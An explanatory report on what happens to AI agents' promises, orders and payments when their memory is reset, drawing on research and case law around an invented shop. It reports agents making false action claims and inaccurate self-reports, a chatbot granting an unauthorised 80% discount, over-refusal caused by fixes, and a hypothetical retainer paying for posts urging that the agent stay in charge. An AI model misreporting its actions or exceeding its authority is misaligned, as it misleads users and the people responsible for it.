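# Commitments AI agents make to people and counterparties that outlive a memory reset

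## What a memory reset erases and what it leaves standing

An AI agent is software that acts for someone over many steps, using tools such as email, payments and calendars. A shop might have one that answers customers, reorders stock, negotiates with suppliers and fills the staff rota. Because of this work, a coffee roaster may be planning next month's delivery and a customer may be waiting for an email. If someone then deletes the agent's memory, the agent loses its record of these dealings, but the roaster and the customer keep theirs.

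The operator is the person or organization that deploys the agent and can reset it, in this case the shop's owner. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent to whom the agent made a commitment. This report uses "agent" in its computing sense. In law, an agent is someone with power to act for another, and calling software an agent does not give it that power.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide an agent system into four parts: the model, the "harness" (software that manages memory, tools and credentials), the environment in which the agent acts, and whoever delegates authority to it. People who are affected by the system but delegated nothing to it are outside it, and Zhu and Cai argue that they need separate channels for notice, complaint and remedy. Most counterparties are in this group. The roaster, for example, did not choose the shop's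 agent and has no say in when the owner resets it.

### Where an agent keeps its past

The language model at the core of an agent retains nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the model as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses, and an agent as such a model inside a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Any continuity therefore comes from text that the surrounding software saves and feeds back to the model. That text is stored in several places, some of which last much longer than others.

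The context window is the shortest-lived form of memory. It holds the text the model reads at each step, including the conversation so far, recent tool results, and any half-finished plan. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this text disappears as soon as the window resets or the process is interrupted, unless the system has saved it elsewhere.

Information that survives a reset is usually kept in a memory store. In OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent across chat channels, the store is a folder of plain text files. One file holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what gets saved to disk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a similar store, a collection of documents that appears to the agent as a directory it can read and edit.

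An agent also needs a list of things to do later, which may be stored in several places. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* assigns a reminder for Friday at nine to the scheduler, an instruction such as "when Alice mentions the launch, ask about rollback" to a database, and a vague ambition to a notes file with a review date. Of the three, only the scheduler runs in the program's server process rather than in the model, so a scheduled job starts on time even if nothing in the agent's context mentions it.

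A memory reset also leaves outside records intact, such as sent mail, supplier orders, calendar invitations, bank payments and the chat on a worker's phone. The operator can read some of these, but others belong entirely to the counterparty.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record and lasting authority as a single thing called "memory", because they are "not interchangeable". For example, an agent can forget that a supplier exists and still hold the card details used to pay that supplier's invoices.

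### What each kind of reset removes

A memory reset deletes or replaces what an agent has stored about its past. People use the word "reset" for at least three operations.

The mildest reset is a new session, which clears the context window. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, a user can start one with a short command or set the program to do so at a fixed hour each day or after a period of inactivity. The same command can also switch to a different model. The new session loads the long-term memory file and, after a manual reset, the notes from today and yesterday, so the agent may still know a good deal. The program discards any background notices still queued for the old session. In Anthropic's system, according to *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the agent loses whatever it built up when the session ends unless the operator has attached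 a memory store.

Resets of this kind can be routine maintenance. In the experiments in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents left running for a few hours grew less active and fell into idle loops, so the researchers reset the session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received an automatic instruction to update its memory files. The next session started without anything the agent had not saved to the workspace by then.

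Wiping the memory store goes further, because the operator deletes the notes themselves. How much this erases depends on the product. On Anthropic's platform, deleting a whole store removes every memory and all its earlier versions. Deleting a single memory leaves its past versions available to the operator for 30 days after they were written, and session transcripts remain until someone deletes them too. The agent may therefore have no record of a deal that its operator could still look up.

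To remove a promise from a running agent's working knowledge, an operator has to clear it from the session as well as the memory store. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested this on three sets of agent tasks. Deleting the stored record didn't change how often its content leaked into the agent's later behavior, which was between 86% and 100% of the time, because the session's own summaries and plans already contained it. Blanking out the original text was not enough either. In 80% of episodes, the agents still acted on a preference that the user had revoked, although they never produced the deleted words.

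OpenClaw's *Reset* describes three scopes for the reset command. The narrowest removes the configuration file. The middle one also removes credentials and conversation history but keeps workspace files and memory. The agent therefore loses the conversations in which it made promises and keeps its notes about them. The most thorough option, a full reset, deletes the program's state and the workspace, and the operator then rebuilds the agent from scratch. A full reset also deletes the shared database, which holds scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*.

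| Where the past is kept | New session | Wiped store | Rebuilt agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Cleared | Survives until the session ends | Cleared |
| Memory store | Kept, often partly reloaded | Deleted | Deleted |
| Task list and scheduled jobs | Kept if saved outside the conversation | Kept if saved outside the store | Deleted if saved on the agent's own system |
| Sent mail, orders, payments | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

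Commitments can outlive a memory reset because traces of them remain in records that other people hold. Research on making AI systems forget has largely not addressed these traces. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that tests of one method for removing an agent's tool skills do not check whether earlier tool calls left information in files, messages or external services. Removing such traces would mean finding each one and changing somebody else's records.

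### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists had a definition of commitment well before language models, and recent work on agents has taken it over. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a commitment as

c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩

where the agent A owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. Suppose an agent tells a colleague, "Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." The colleague is the creditor, booking the room called Maple is the action, and a final agenda is the condition. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, add a time window for the action and a way of being released from it. "Creditor" means the same as counterparty here, and the party on the other end is the debtor. Both papers put the agent in the debtor's place, which is convenient for an experiment but leaves open who would have to pay.

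Tang and colleagues' definition excludes statements of ability ("I can set reminders") and suggestions to the user ("you could set a phone alarm"). It also excludes text the agent drafts on the user's behalf, which they reason doesn't commit the agent itself. This last exclusion suits a study in which every commitment is owed to the user, but it fits less well in a shop, where the agent itself sends messages in the shop's name to outsiders who will rely on them.

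The two papers address who can cancel a promise in a group chat and whether an agent has any means of keeping the promises it makes, so applying them to resets is an inference, though a small one. None of the four parts of a commitment is a memory. A debtor who forgets a debt is still the debtor, the condition can still come true, and the counterparty can still be waiting. Deleting the agent's notes does not by itself change whether someone owes the action, though it does change the chance that anyone performs it.

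Commitments in trade come in several forms, and four are worth telling apart.

- A promise is an undertaking by one side. The counterparty may owe nothing in return.
- An order creates duties both ways, with goods due from the seller and money from the buyer.
- A negotiated term fixes the conditions of later dealings, such as a price. Nobody has to deliver or pay until someone buys on those terms.
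- An ongoing arrangement has a condition that keeps coming true, so that the same duty returns every week or month until an end date arrives or someone stops it.

The forms overlap. A monthly standing order is both an order and an ongoing arrangement.

### A shop's agent, reset on 1 June

In this invented example, an agent has handled purchasing, customer messages and staffing for some months at a shop that sells coffee, cups and mugs. On 1 June the owner resets the agent, which keeps its tools but has no notes about anything it agreed to before. Six commitments from before the reset still stand.

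| Commitment | Counterparty | What the shop's side owes | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Coffee order | Roaster | $300 a month, for 20 kg at $15 a kg | Each monthly delivery, with no end date | Order and ongoing arrangement |
| (b) Discount | Customer | 80% off a $4,000 order | The customer goes ahead with the order | Promise |
| (c) Cup price | Supplier's agent | Dealing at the agreed price for six months | The shop buys cups | Negotiated term |
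| (d) Mug email | Customer | An email | Mugs are back in stock | Promise |
| (e) Saturday shifts | Worker | Work every Saturday through August | Each Saturday arrives | Promise |
| (f) Retainer | Freelancer | $200 a month for 12 months, two of them paid | Each month arrives | Ongoing arrangement |

The sums are small. The coffee order costs $3,600 a year until someone stops it. The shop loses $1,600 on the discounted order, because the customer pays $800 for goods that cost the shop $2,400. The retainer has ten payments left, totaling $2,000.

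The agent promised to email the customer about the mugs but set up no job to send the email. This is close to what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. The freelancer's work is writing online posts, including some arguing that the shop should keep the agent in charge.

### Memory, other stored state and effects in the world

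*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), is the fullest attempt to sort out what persists around an agent. It codes 435 works, most of them from 2023 to 2026. An agent counts as "always-on" if what it does now depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. An agent that wakes once a day qualifies if it reads its old notes, but running all day isn't enough if the agent clears everything between requests. The shop's agent clearly met this definition until 1 June.

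Ding and colleagues argue that studying memory alone is too narrow, because what an agent does next also depends on things that aren't usually called memories, such as a half-completed purchase, a revoked access token or a calendar trigger about to fire. The survey sorts such things into three layers. The first holds what the agent carries forward: records of events, facts, preferences, skills, triggers, and a task ledger of open obligations and deadlines. The second holds the information that governs those items, such as who authorized them, where they came from and how to delete them.

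The third layer is what the survey calls external commitments: payments issued, messages sent, files deleted, and records created in other people's systems. These "are not internal state", and the agent often cannot literally undo them because it does not own what it changed. Sometimes the best available remedy is compensation, a further action that offsets the first, such as a refund after a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey's corpus offer any rollback mechanism. That count is rough because the corpus is not a complete census and the figure combines rollback for scheduled re-runs with rollback for recovering a session. It still suggests that researchers have worked far more on helping agents accumulate history than on undoing or offsetting its effects.

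"External commitment" is a slightly awkward term next to the four-part definition, because most of the survey's examples are things the agent has already done. The agent sent the message about the mugs weeks ago, which makes it an external effect, but hasn't yet sent the email it promised in that message. Both matter to the shop, because the customer has the message as evidence and wants the email.

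The survey proposes that every outside effect should carry a link to the internal records that justified it, so that when a record turns out to be bad, someone can find and repair the effects it caused. Ding and colleagues have stale or poisoned records in mind, but their argument can be extended, by inference, to a deliberate wipe, which deletes the records and leaves their outside effects in place. After 1 June the roaster still has an order for 20 kg a month on its books, but the shop may have no record of why the agent chose that amount, or that it left out an end date on purpose. Ding and colleagues observe that an agent that forgets everything between tasks satisfies their rules for stored state only because it has none. The shop's agent would satisfy them after the wipe for the same reason, even though the coffee would still be arriving.

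Looking at that delivery, the owner has to work out which of the six commitments will go ahead if nobody does anything, and which will fail without anyone noticing. Does the shop, the agent, or nobody owe the customer an 80% discount that no human approved? If the worker's manager tells the agent to forget about Saturdays, does the worker still have a claim? Can the owner refuse to sell at a $1,600 loss, ask for different terms, or cancel? The mug promise may exist only as one line in a customer's chat history, and it isn't obvious how the owner would find it or what to tell the customer afterwards. The freelancer expects $200 this month for work that includes arguing that the agent should stay in charge, and the owner has to decide whether it matters if the agent meant the retainer to do that.

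## Which of an agent's promises can survive a reset

The agent had set up nothing to send the mug email, so that promise was already at risk before anyone deleted the agent's notes. The effect of the 1 June wipe on the promise therefore depends on the state the promise was in on 31 May.

### A test for empty promises

Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if no path through the agent's tools and runtime could carry out the act when its condition holds and within the promised time. Besides the tools, they check whether the runtime lets the agent act after the current turn, schedule later actions or react to events, keep memory between sessions, and create obligations for other people. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back. An operator can spot an empty promise from a single reply and the agent's configuration. A broken promise was possible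 to keep at the start, so the operator can detect the failure only from later events.

An agent's promise can be empty in three ways. In a capability failure, the agent lacks the tool to do what it promised, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool. In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running when the act is due, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes says "I'll remind you tomorrow". In an agentive failure, the act depends on someone else, and the agent has no way to commit that person to it, as when an agent that cannot file a ticket says "a colleague will call you back today".

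A promise is anchored if the agent, in the same turn, calls a tool that can bring it about, for example by creating the reminder, writing to memory or filing the ticket. If an agent has a reminder tool and promises a reminder for nine o'clock but never calls the tool, its promise is feasible but unanchored. The agent also misleads the user if, instead of promising, it reports "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when no reminder exists, which Tang and colleagues call a false action claim.

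Agents' false claims about their actions are part of a wider pattern of misreporting their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes.

### How often agents make them

To measure this, Tang and colleagues gave language models 293 requests that required something to happen after the conversation. Users asked for a reminder, monitoring of an event, a call from a person, a delivery the next day, or a fact to be remembered for next time. The researchers tested the requests in five setups. The first gave the model no tools, and the second gave it only basic ones, such as a clock and a document search, that can't act after the conversation ends. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between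 sessions, or a way to pass work to human staff.

Each setup came in two versions, with and without a short paragraph of facts about the runtime, and in two roles, a general assistant and a utility company's support agent. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) produced 23,440 replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, produced another 5,860.

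When the open-weight models acted as a general assistant with no tools and no facts about the runtime, they failed in 45.9% of replies, 37.2% with an empty promise and 8.7% with a false action claim. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies and made no false action claim in any setup. Its replies mostly said that it couldn't do what the user wanted or explained how the user could do it.

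The open-weight models' failure rate was 32.8% with the basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with tickets and 14.8% with a scheduler. Each added tool removed only the failures it addressed, so models with a scheduler still promised to send emails or remember things without the tools to do so. When a promise was feasible but needed a tool call, the open-weight models failed to make the call 7.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail.

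The support role is closer to the shop's agent. Without tools, it failed less often than the general assistant (30.6%) but made more promises on other people's behalf. Agentive failures made up 27.3% of its promises, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. To check the labels, two people annotated 300 of the open-weight models' replies, 100 of them independently. They agreed almost completely (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automated checker caught 92% of the failures the annotators found, but about three in ten of the failures it flagged were false alarms, typically because it labeled a refusal or a question as a promise. If every disputed case counts as a success, the 45.9% falls to 31.5%.

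The choice of requests matters about as much. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and with no tools those failed 51.7% of the time across both roles, compared with 26.2% for requests taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% for those from customer support. A shop running a recent frontier model should probably expect a failure rate of a few percent, but a busy one would still build up a fair number of promises that nothing will carry out.

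### What each fix gained and cost

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest was the paragraph of facts about the runtime. The second was a "capability card", which instructed the model to either call the right tool now or decline. The third ran the checker on each finished reply and had the same model rewrite any that the checker flagged. A model can avoid empty promises by refusing everything, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of requests the agent could have served but declined. The table shows changes in percentage points for the general assistant.

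| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts helped only when the agent had no way to act later. When it had a scheduler, telling it that it could not otherwise act between messages did not make it use the scheduler. The card removed most failures in the setup without tools, but with a scheduler it made models turn down reminders they could have set. With a scheduler, rewriting did best on both failures and over-refusal, although it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the memory setup.

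Rewriting a promise never adds the missing tool call. When "I'll remind you" is changed to an admission that no reminder is coming, the user still gets no reminder but knows to set one. The agent also makes fewer promises that a reset could break.

### Applying the test again after a wipe

Tang and colleagues judge a promise at the moment the agent makes it. By inference, the same test can be applied again after a reset, counting only what the reset left in place. The agent usually has the same tools as before, but it may lack anything that would start the promised act, or the details of whom the act was for and on what terms. Whether the promise can survive then depends mostly on where the commitment is stored.

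An order that someone else has accepted needs nothing more from the agent. The roaster will deliver because the order is on its books. The danger is that the agent will order again. Ding and colleagues describe agents that, after being restored from a saved checkpoint, send slightly different versions of earlier requests and so repeat payments or other irreversible acts. A wiped agent could make a similar mistake if it saw that coffee was low, found no order in its notes and bought another 20 kg.

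A promise anchored in a scheduler or a ticket can also be carried out after a reset, since neither depends on the agent's memory to trigger it. But the job has to contain the details. Tang and colleagues' checker looks only for a call to the right tool, not whether the call matches the promise, so a job reading "email her about the mugs" would pass. After a reset, the agent could no longer look up who "her" was, and the job would start with no address to write to.

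Some products also tie jobs to a conversation, so that clearing the conversation stops the job:

- In OpenClaw, resetting the session of a job while it is running cancels that run. A recurring job keeps its next date, but a one-off job ends, according to OpenClaw. Archiving a session disables the jobs bound to it, and OpenClaw's *Manage automations* warns that restoring the session does not switch them back on.
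- In ChatGPT, deleting or archiving a chat pauses the task associated with it, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.
- In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the basic kind of scheduled task stops when the session closes, and a recurring one expires after seven days. Cloud and desktop tasks run independently of any session.

An operator tidying up old chats could therefore accidentally stop a promised reminder. After OpenClaw's middle reset, a job might instead start on time but fail because the reset deleted the login it needed.

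A promise anchored only in memory is the least likely to survive a reset. In the experiment's memory setup, an agent asked to remember a shellfish allergy for next time could anchor its promise by writing the allergy to the store. If the store is deleted, the agent can't keep that promise. The promise was feasible when the agent made it, so it wasn't empty, but that doesn't help the customer. The same is true of a promise that exists only in the conversation or in a notes file, where the agent would have had to come across it at the right moment.

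A reset removes any chance that an agent will keep a promise held only in its memory, but that chance was often not very good even with memory intact. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) put eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps, in which they had to carry on with everyday activities and notice when to act on earlier instructions. The best of eight ways of setting up the agent scored 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken actions. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, is now well behind the frontier, so current agents may do better. But in 8% to 64% of runs in the more recent experiments of Wei and colleagues, six models with no policy on cancellations dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 17% of runs, partly because one type of request left out the text the agent was meant to post.

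A promise can partly survive a reset if a message from the counterparty triggers it. Tang and colleagues never count "once you send the file, I'll review it" as empty, because the agent will run again when the file arrives. It will still run after a reset, and the counterparty can repeat the terms, but the agent has to take the counterparty's word for them.

### The shop's six commitments

For the shop, this gives the following picture if nobody steps in after 1 June.

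| Commitment | Where it still exists | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Coffee order | The roaster's books | Coffee arrives every month. Payment continues if the roaster charges a stored card. |
| (b) Discount | The customer's copy of the chat | The customer orders, and the agent asks for $4,000 unless the discount is already in the checkout system. |
| (c) Cup price | The records of the supplier's agent | The shop gets the agreed price if the supplier applies it. Otherwise it may overpay without noticing. |
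| (d) Mug email | The customer's copy of the chat | The mugs arrive and no email goes out. |
| (e) Saturday shifts | The worker's phone, and the rota if the agent filled it in | The agent may give any Saturday missing from the rota to someone else. |
| (f) Retainer | The freelancer's records, and the bank if the agent set up a monthly payment | The bank keeps paying. If the agent made each payment itself, the payments stop. |

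Whether a promise is stored outside the agent has little to do with how important it is. A retainer could run to the end of its term without anyone deciding to continue it, while a promised email that costs nothing goes unsent after a reset because no outside system was set up to send it.

The agent could send emails, so the mug email was not a capability failure. The promise depended on whether the agent could have been running when the mugs came back into stock. If it ran only when a person wrote to it, the promise was a temporal failure and empty from the start, and the wipe made it no less feasible.

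But the shop's agent also reorders stock, so it would probably have been running when the delivery came in. If so, the promise was feasible but unanchored. Until the end of May, the agent could have saved it by setting up a job late, or by noticing the promise in its notes while recording the delivery. The second was unlikely to work. Some of Liu and Gabriel's tasks depended on information other than the time that the agent had to check for itself, and the best setup caught only 15.8% of these. After the wipe, the agent can do neither, because nothing in its records connects a box of mugs with that customer.

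Suppose the agent had instead told the customer "I've put you on the waiting list" when there was no list. That false claim could do further damage after a milder reset that clears the conversation but keeps the notes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out that an overclaim can be checked against the agent's own tool records. Those records are in the agent's context when it makes the claim, but they would not be in context in a new session. The agent might then find only a note that the customer was on the list, and do nothing further.

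One tool call in May, to schedule a daily stock check, would have prevented all this. If the job had contained the customer's address, the name of the mug and the text of the message, it could have sent the email even after the agent forgot the conversation.

### Promises the agent cannot keep but someone may owe

Whether anyone owes an act is separate from whether the agent can perform it. In the case of the mug email, the owner can open the shop's inbox and write to the customer in a minute. Tang and colleagues start from the philosophers' point that a promise presupposes a speaker able to carry it out. But when the speaker is software answering for a business, a promise the agent cannot keep may still bind someone. The business may have means that the agent lacks, and the customer, who cannot see the agent's list of tools, may already have relied on the answer.

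Air Canada's support chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffat, that he could buy full-price tickets to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. He bought the tickets, and a Canadian tribunal ruled that the airline must pay him a refund, according to CBS News' *Air Canada chatbot costs airline discount it wrongly offered customer*. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports a Chinese case with the opposite outcome. A chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus, insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan to prove it. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the offer expressed no legal intent. The shop's situation is much closer to Moffat's case, in which a customer spent money relying on what a company's chatbot told him about the company's own fares.

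*The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes an even closer case, in which a chatbot with no authority to offer discounts generated a code for 80% off. The checkout system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid. The rejected code shows only that the system could not apply the discount, and the refund ended the dispute without settling whether the business owed it.

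An agent or a bank can also carry out an act that nobody owes any longer. Suppose the freelancer had agreed in May to end the retainer, and the agent had recorded this only in its notes. The wipe would have deleted that record, and the bank would still send $200 on the next payment date.

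## Who owes what the agent promised

A bank transfer shows only that somebody once gave an instruction. To find out what the shop still owes, the owner has to ask whose promises the agent was making. Under the usual legal answer, which has four steps, the reset has almost no effect.

1. Software is not a legal person, so the agent itself owes nobody anything.
2. The law treats the agent's dealings on the shop's behalf as the shop's own.
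3. What the shop owes does not depend on what its software remembers.
4. Resetting the agent therefore discharges nothing.

The statutes and rulings behind these steps concern software that made a deal or a statement. None covers a wiped memory, so the conclusion about resets is an inference. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the agent's dealings count as the shop's own.

### Why the agent itself owes nothing

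Legal systems widely agree that an AI agent cannot itself be a party to a contract. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law on acting for others, excludes inanimate objects from being either principal or agent. Only human beings and bodies given legal personality by statute, such as companies, can make contracts. The guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". The Hangzhou Internet Court took the same view of the chatbot that offered a user 100,000 yuan.

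A legislature could decide otherwise, but that might not help the roaster much. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, points out that an agent in the legal sense is liable for losses it causes and so needs assets of its own, but the shop's agent has only the shop's card. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but it has always worked through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace.

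A fresh agent that cannot remember a promise owes nothing in law, because on UNCITRAL's description the old agent owed nothing either. The moral question is harder. A person who forgets a promise normally still has to keep it because the same person made it, but one can doubt whether an agent with the same model and none of the same notes is the same promisor. The shop doesn't have to settle this. If a new employee opens a letter in which a predecessor promised delivery by Friday, arranging the delivery is part of the job, even though the new employee didn't make the promise. By inference, a fresh agent that learns about the mug email should treat it as the shop's promise and either send the email or ask the owner.

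### How the agent's dealings become the shop's

In the United States, part of the answer predates language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) for states to enact, and every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. A program and a person can also form one. The official comments add that the intention contract law requires "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The owner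 therefore can't escape the coffee order by showing that no person decided to buy 20 kg a month.

Under the Act, a shop can't escape a contract just because no human was involved, but most of contract law stays the same, including the rules on mistake. Other law also determines whether a particular message counts as the shop's. The drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions. They foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", but left courts to decide how the definition should apply to such software, which includes an agent that improvises an 80% discount.

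UNCITRAL's model law covers attribution, though it has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A surprising outcome doesn't change this, so the discount would count as the shop's action even though the owner never imagined it. But article 7 only identifies the person behind the output, and other rules determine what that person owes. One is the optional article 8, which would stop the customer from relying on the discount if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

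The Restatement reaches a similar result by treating programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user has the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool. Helms and colleagues retell the Restatement's illustration, in which an owner trains a dog to go into town with a pack, and a shopkeeper fills the pack with beer and bills the owner. When the dog starts making trips on its own, the owner must pay for those too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that the owner hadn't ordered them. Whether the dog remembers the trips doesn't matter. The example fits the roaster well, since the roaster has a regular arrangement with the shop. It fits the discount less well, because the dog only fetches beer, while a language model can offer a customer almost anything.

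### Actual and apparent authority

When a business deals through a human employee, the legal question is usually what authority the employee had. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the principal to allow. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the task was urgent and the boss gave no instructions about cost.

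By the same reasoning, an owner who told the shop's agent to keep coffee in stock probably authorized a monthly order at an ordinary price. It is much harder to find an instruction that would make it reasonable to sell goods for a third of what they cost. Asking what software reasonably believed is also awkward. Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of harms to prevent by technical means, such as limits on the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more willing to use agency law as a framework, alongside the economic theory of principals and agents.

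Apparent authority depends on what the principal led the other party to reasonably believe, not on the principal's instructions, which that party has never seen. Helms and colleagues apply it to chatbots by analogy. If a company invites customers to bring their order problems to its "smart assistant", those customers may be justified in treating its answers as the company's. A bot that a firm deploys to negotiate contracts would very likely bind the firm even when it malfunctions, unless the malfunction should have been obvious.

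The word "reasonably" sets the limits. One customer instructed a car dealer's chatbot to agree to everything and then got it to "sell" a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce that deal, but they say "maybe" if the customer had offered the full sticker price. An order-tracking bot that promises free shipping might also exceed what its company presented it as authorized to do.

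The shop's owner let the agent negotiate with suppliers in the shop's name, so the suppliers can probably hold the shop to the coffee order and the cup price. The customer's claim to the discount is more doubtful. Shops do sometimes sell at 80% off, and the customer could not see what the goods cost the shop. But a discount of that size on a $4,000 order might make a reasonable buyer check it, and the claim would be weaker still if the customer had talked the agent into the discount.

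### One party or two?

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the *Restatement (Third)*, considers how far these doctrines should reach. Mik reports that she regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and as the legal agent of neither. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and it brings other rules with it, such as treating the principal as knowing what the agent knew. DeMott warns against borrowing its vocabulary piecemeal. She still thinks apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when somebody holds out a tool in dealings with others.

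Mik agrees with most of this but has two objections to the last part. First, if the agent is a tool, its user is already responsible, and apparent authority adds nothing. Second, the doctrine assumes that the customer perceives both a principal and someone acting for it. Mik doubts that a shopper who deals with a bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon. The doctrine is even harder to apply when the software works in the background or deals only with another agent.

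Mik seems right about a chat window on a shop's own site. The roaster's position is less clear, because a supplier who gets emails signed "purchasing assistant" may well picture a buyer acting for a shop. In either case the shop is the party that owes, but the limit on its liability comes from a different rule. Under apparent authority, the customer's belief that the agent had authority must be reasonable. If the chat is the shop speaking, the limit comes from the ordinary law of offers, under which a statement is an offer only if it justifies the other person in thinking that saying yes will close the deal. For an 80% discount, the two tests would probably give the same answer most of the time.

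### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, though its answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

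The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing a promise. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The legal basis would matter to the shop, because a misrepresentation claim compensates people for losses from relying on a false statement, and the discount customer who hasn't yet ordered may have lost nothing. If the discount is an enforceable promise, the same customer has a claim to $3,200 off.

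A German appeal court has also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a cosmetic treatment company's chatbot falsely described the company's two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. This case too concerned a misstatement of fact rather than a promise. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible under unfair competition law. It banned the claims but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

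The Hangzhou ruling of December 2025 went against Liang, a user whom a chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan in compensation. According to the Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), the chatbot admitted its error once Liang supplied the university's own admissions information, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did, for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court refused to attribute the offer to the company because the chatbot was not its agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey an intention to pay compensation. The court also held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the offer, because the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court found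 no actual harm either, since the false information had not affected Liang's later decisions.

This is the best authority against the shop's customers, but some of its reasoning applies to the shop better than the rest. One reason was that the company had released a general-purpose chatbot and had not authorized it to speak for the company. That reason would be much weaker here, because the shop's owner deployed the agent specifically to place orders and deal with customers. But the point about uncertain output would apply to any language model, and a court that accepted it in full might let a shop avoid its agent's promises by posting a notice that AI makes mistakes. The Canadian tribunal started from the opposite assumption, that customers may believe what they read on a company's website.

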